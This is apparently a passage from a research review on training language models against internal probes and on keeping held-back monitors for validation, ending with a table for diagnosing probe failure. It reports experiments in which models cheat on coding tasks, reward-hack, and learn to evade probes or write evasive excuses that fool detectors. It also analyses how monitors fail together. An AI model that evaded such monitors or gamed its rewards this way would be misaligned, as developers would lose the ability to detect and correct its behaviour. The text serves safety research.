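Byrnes agrees with the prohibition for ordinary training of language models, but argues for an exception. In his simplified account of the human brain, one part learns beliefs by predicting events, and another learns to assign value to those beliefs. A reward can depend on the beliefs without directly changing them, so it creates no gradient that makes them harder to read. He models the values as a linear function of the beliefs, so the arrangement resembles a linear probe on a frozen encoder and has the same weakness. Byrnes later added that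 if a deceptive plan that avoids detection already exists, the reward can still make it more common.

Another view is that the risk depends on what the probe detects and how much the model loses by avoiding detection. If the probe detects something the bad behaviour requires, evasion also makes the behaviour less effective, whereas a model can evade a probe that detects a correlate with little loss. Jiang and colleagues' results with coding agents fit this pattern, since training defeated a classifier based on words but not one based on features of the code and tests.

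This principle is hard to apply in advance. Even when a network relies on a feature, it can start to represent that feature in a new direction, as Fel and colleagues' bird classifier did with the background. So besides showing that a model uses a probe's direction before training, one has to show that the alternatives are worse for the model, and no test described so far does that.

How much reward a model can gain by evading the probe also depends on the task. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* contrasts Gupta and Jenner's experiment, where no honest answer could earn a high reward, with the hallucination experiment, where a model could state what it knew and otherwise admit ignorance. Wong and colleagues' programming task was closer to Gupta and Jenner's, because an undetected cheat earned more than twice as much reward as the average honest attempt, even if the probe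 never flagged honest work by mistake.

Stronger penalties may help when a good honest solution is available. According to the same review, Taufeeque and colleagues found that high enough penalties on the probe score and on KL usually led to honest solutions in all four models they tested. These solutions passed as many tests as solutions from models with no incentive to cheat. But stronger penalties backfired in some of Wong and colleagues' runs, so the right strength probably depends on the task and has to be found by monitoring each run.

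Opinions also differed on whether to refit a probe during training. One worry was that repeated refitting would remove all the information a linear probe could read, while a fixed probe would leave that information for a later probe to find. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness stayed decodable despite refitting, but the runs lasted at most 50 steps, so they do not show what happens in long ones.

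*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* focuses on repeated rounds of training. Suppose each round of ordinary training creates ten bad behaviours, and training against a probe then removes the nine that the probe detects. After 20 rounds, 20 bad behaviours remain and the probe detects none of them. This would happen because training removed only the behaviours the probe could detect, even if it never changed a behaviour in a way that hid it from the probe.

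The same post proposes evaluating the version of the model saved before such training and publishing it alongside the new one. The old version is useful for comparison and can reveal tendencies that the later training hid. The new version still needs its own tests, because the later training may have created behaviours that the old one doesn't have.

### Which measures to hold back

Most sides in this debate agree that developers need some measure they have not trained against. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* accepts training on internals only if measures uncorrelated with the training signal remain for validation. It distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Two measures may share blind spots from the start, or they may get worse together when a developer optimises against one of them.

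Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often a reward probe and a held-back monitor miss the same bad outputs. Suppose each misses 10% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, the monitor catches 90% of the bad outputs that the probe misses. If their misses overlap heavily, it might catch only 20%. This catch rate matters most because training against the probe makes the bad outputs that it misses more common. A developer can estimate the rate before training by collecting known bad outputs, keeping the ones that the probe misses, and counting how many the monitor catches. The estimate may be too optimistic, because training can produce kinds of output that are not in the collection.

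Measures that will get worse together are harder to identify in advance. In the hardcoding experiment, several general deception probes failed together although nobody had trained against any of them, so holding one back would have provided little protection. A second probe fitted to the same labels, or to the same kind of text, is therefore a weak check even if its weights point in a different direction.

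The review argues that probes still offer more independent checks than monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because developers can fit new probes to other data or layers, while no text monitor can detect a computation the model no longer writes out. It also says that readers can easily recognise the evasive texts found so far, such as elaborate excuses for cheating. This is only moderately reassuring, since texts that fooled both the probe and the reader would not have been counted.

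The most independent ways to judge outputs, such as exact checks and careful human labels, don't use the encoder at all. Developers wanted a probe because these methods are too expensive to use on every output, but they can afford a few hundred labels per checkpoint. They can then use probes on other encoders, fitted to other data, to search for rare failures that a small sample would miss.

A held-back measure gradually loses its independence as developers use it. Each time they use it to stop a run, choose a checkpoint or redesign a probe, they select for outputs that score well on it. Developers can use one measure for these decisions and keep another, with its own labels, for a single test at the end. If the model fails that test and they retrain it until it passes, they have started to train against the second measure too, and need a new one.

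| Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but labelled quality stalls or falls | Label fresh outputs from this checkpoint and the best earlier one | Return to the better checkpoint, and add overrated outputs to the probe's training data before continuing |
| Accuracy falls at the old cutoff | Compute the old probe's AUROC on current outputs; it is still high | Set a new cutoff from examples of both classes |
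| The old probe's AUROC falls | Fit a new probe to current outputs and test it on others; it works | Replace the old probe after checking the new one for correlates |
| A new linear probe also fails | Repeat the fit on the original model with the same texts; then try other layers and a nonlinear probe | Use whichever reader works, or return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training signal |
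| A new probe works but bad outputs are still common | Count bad outputs with independent labels | Change how the score enters training, for example by using a saved copy of the model |
| The probe reports no problems after repeated training against it | Apply a held-back measure, chosen for catching outputs that the probe misses | Investigate what it finds without adding that measure to the reward |
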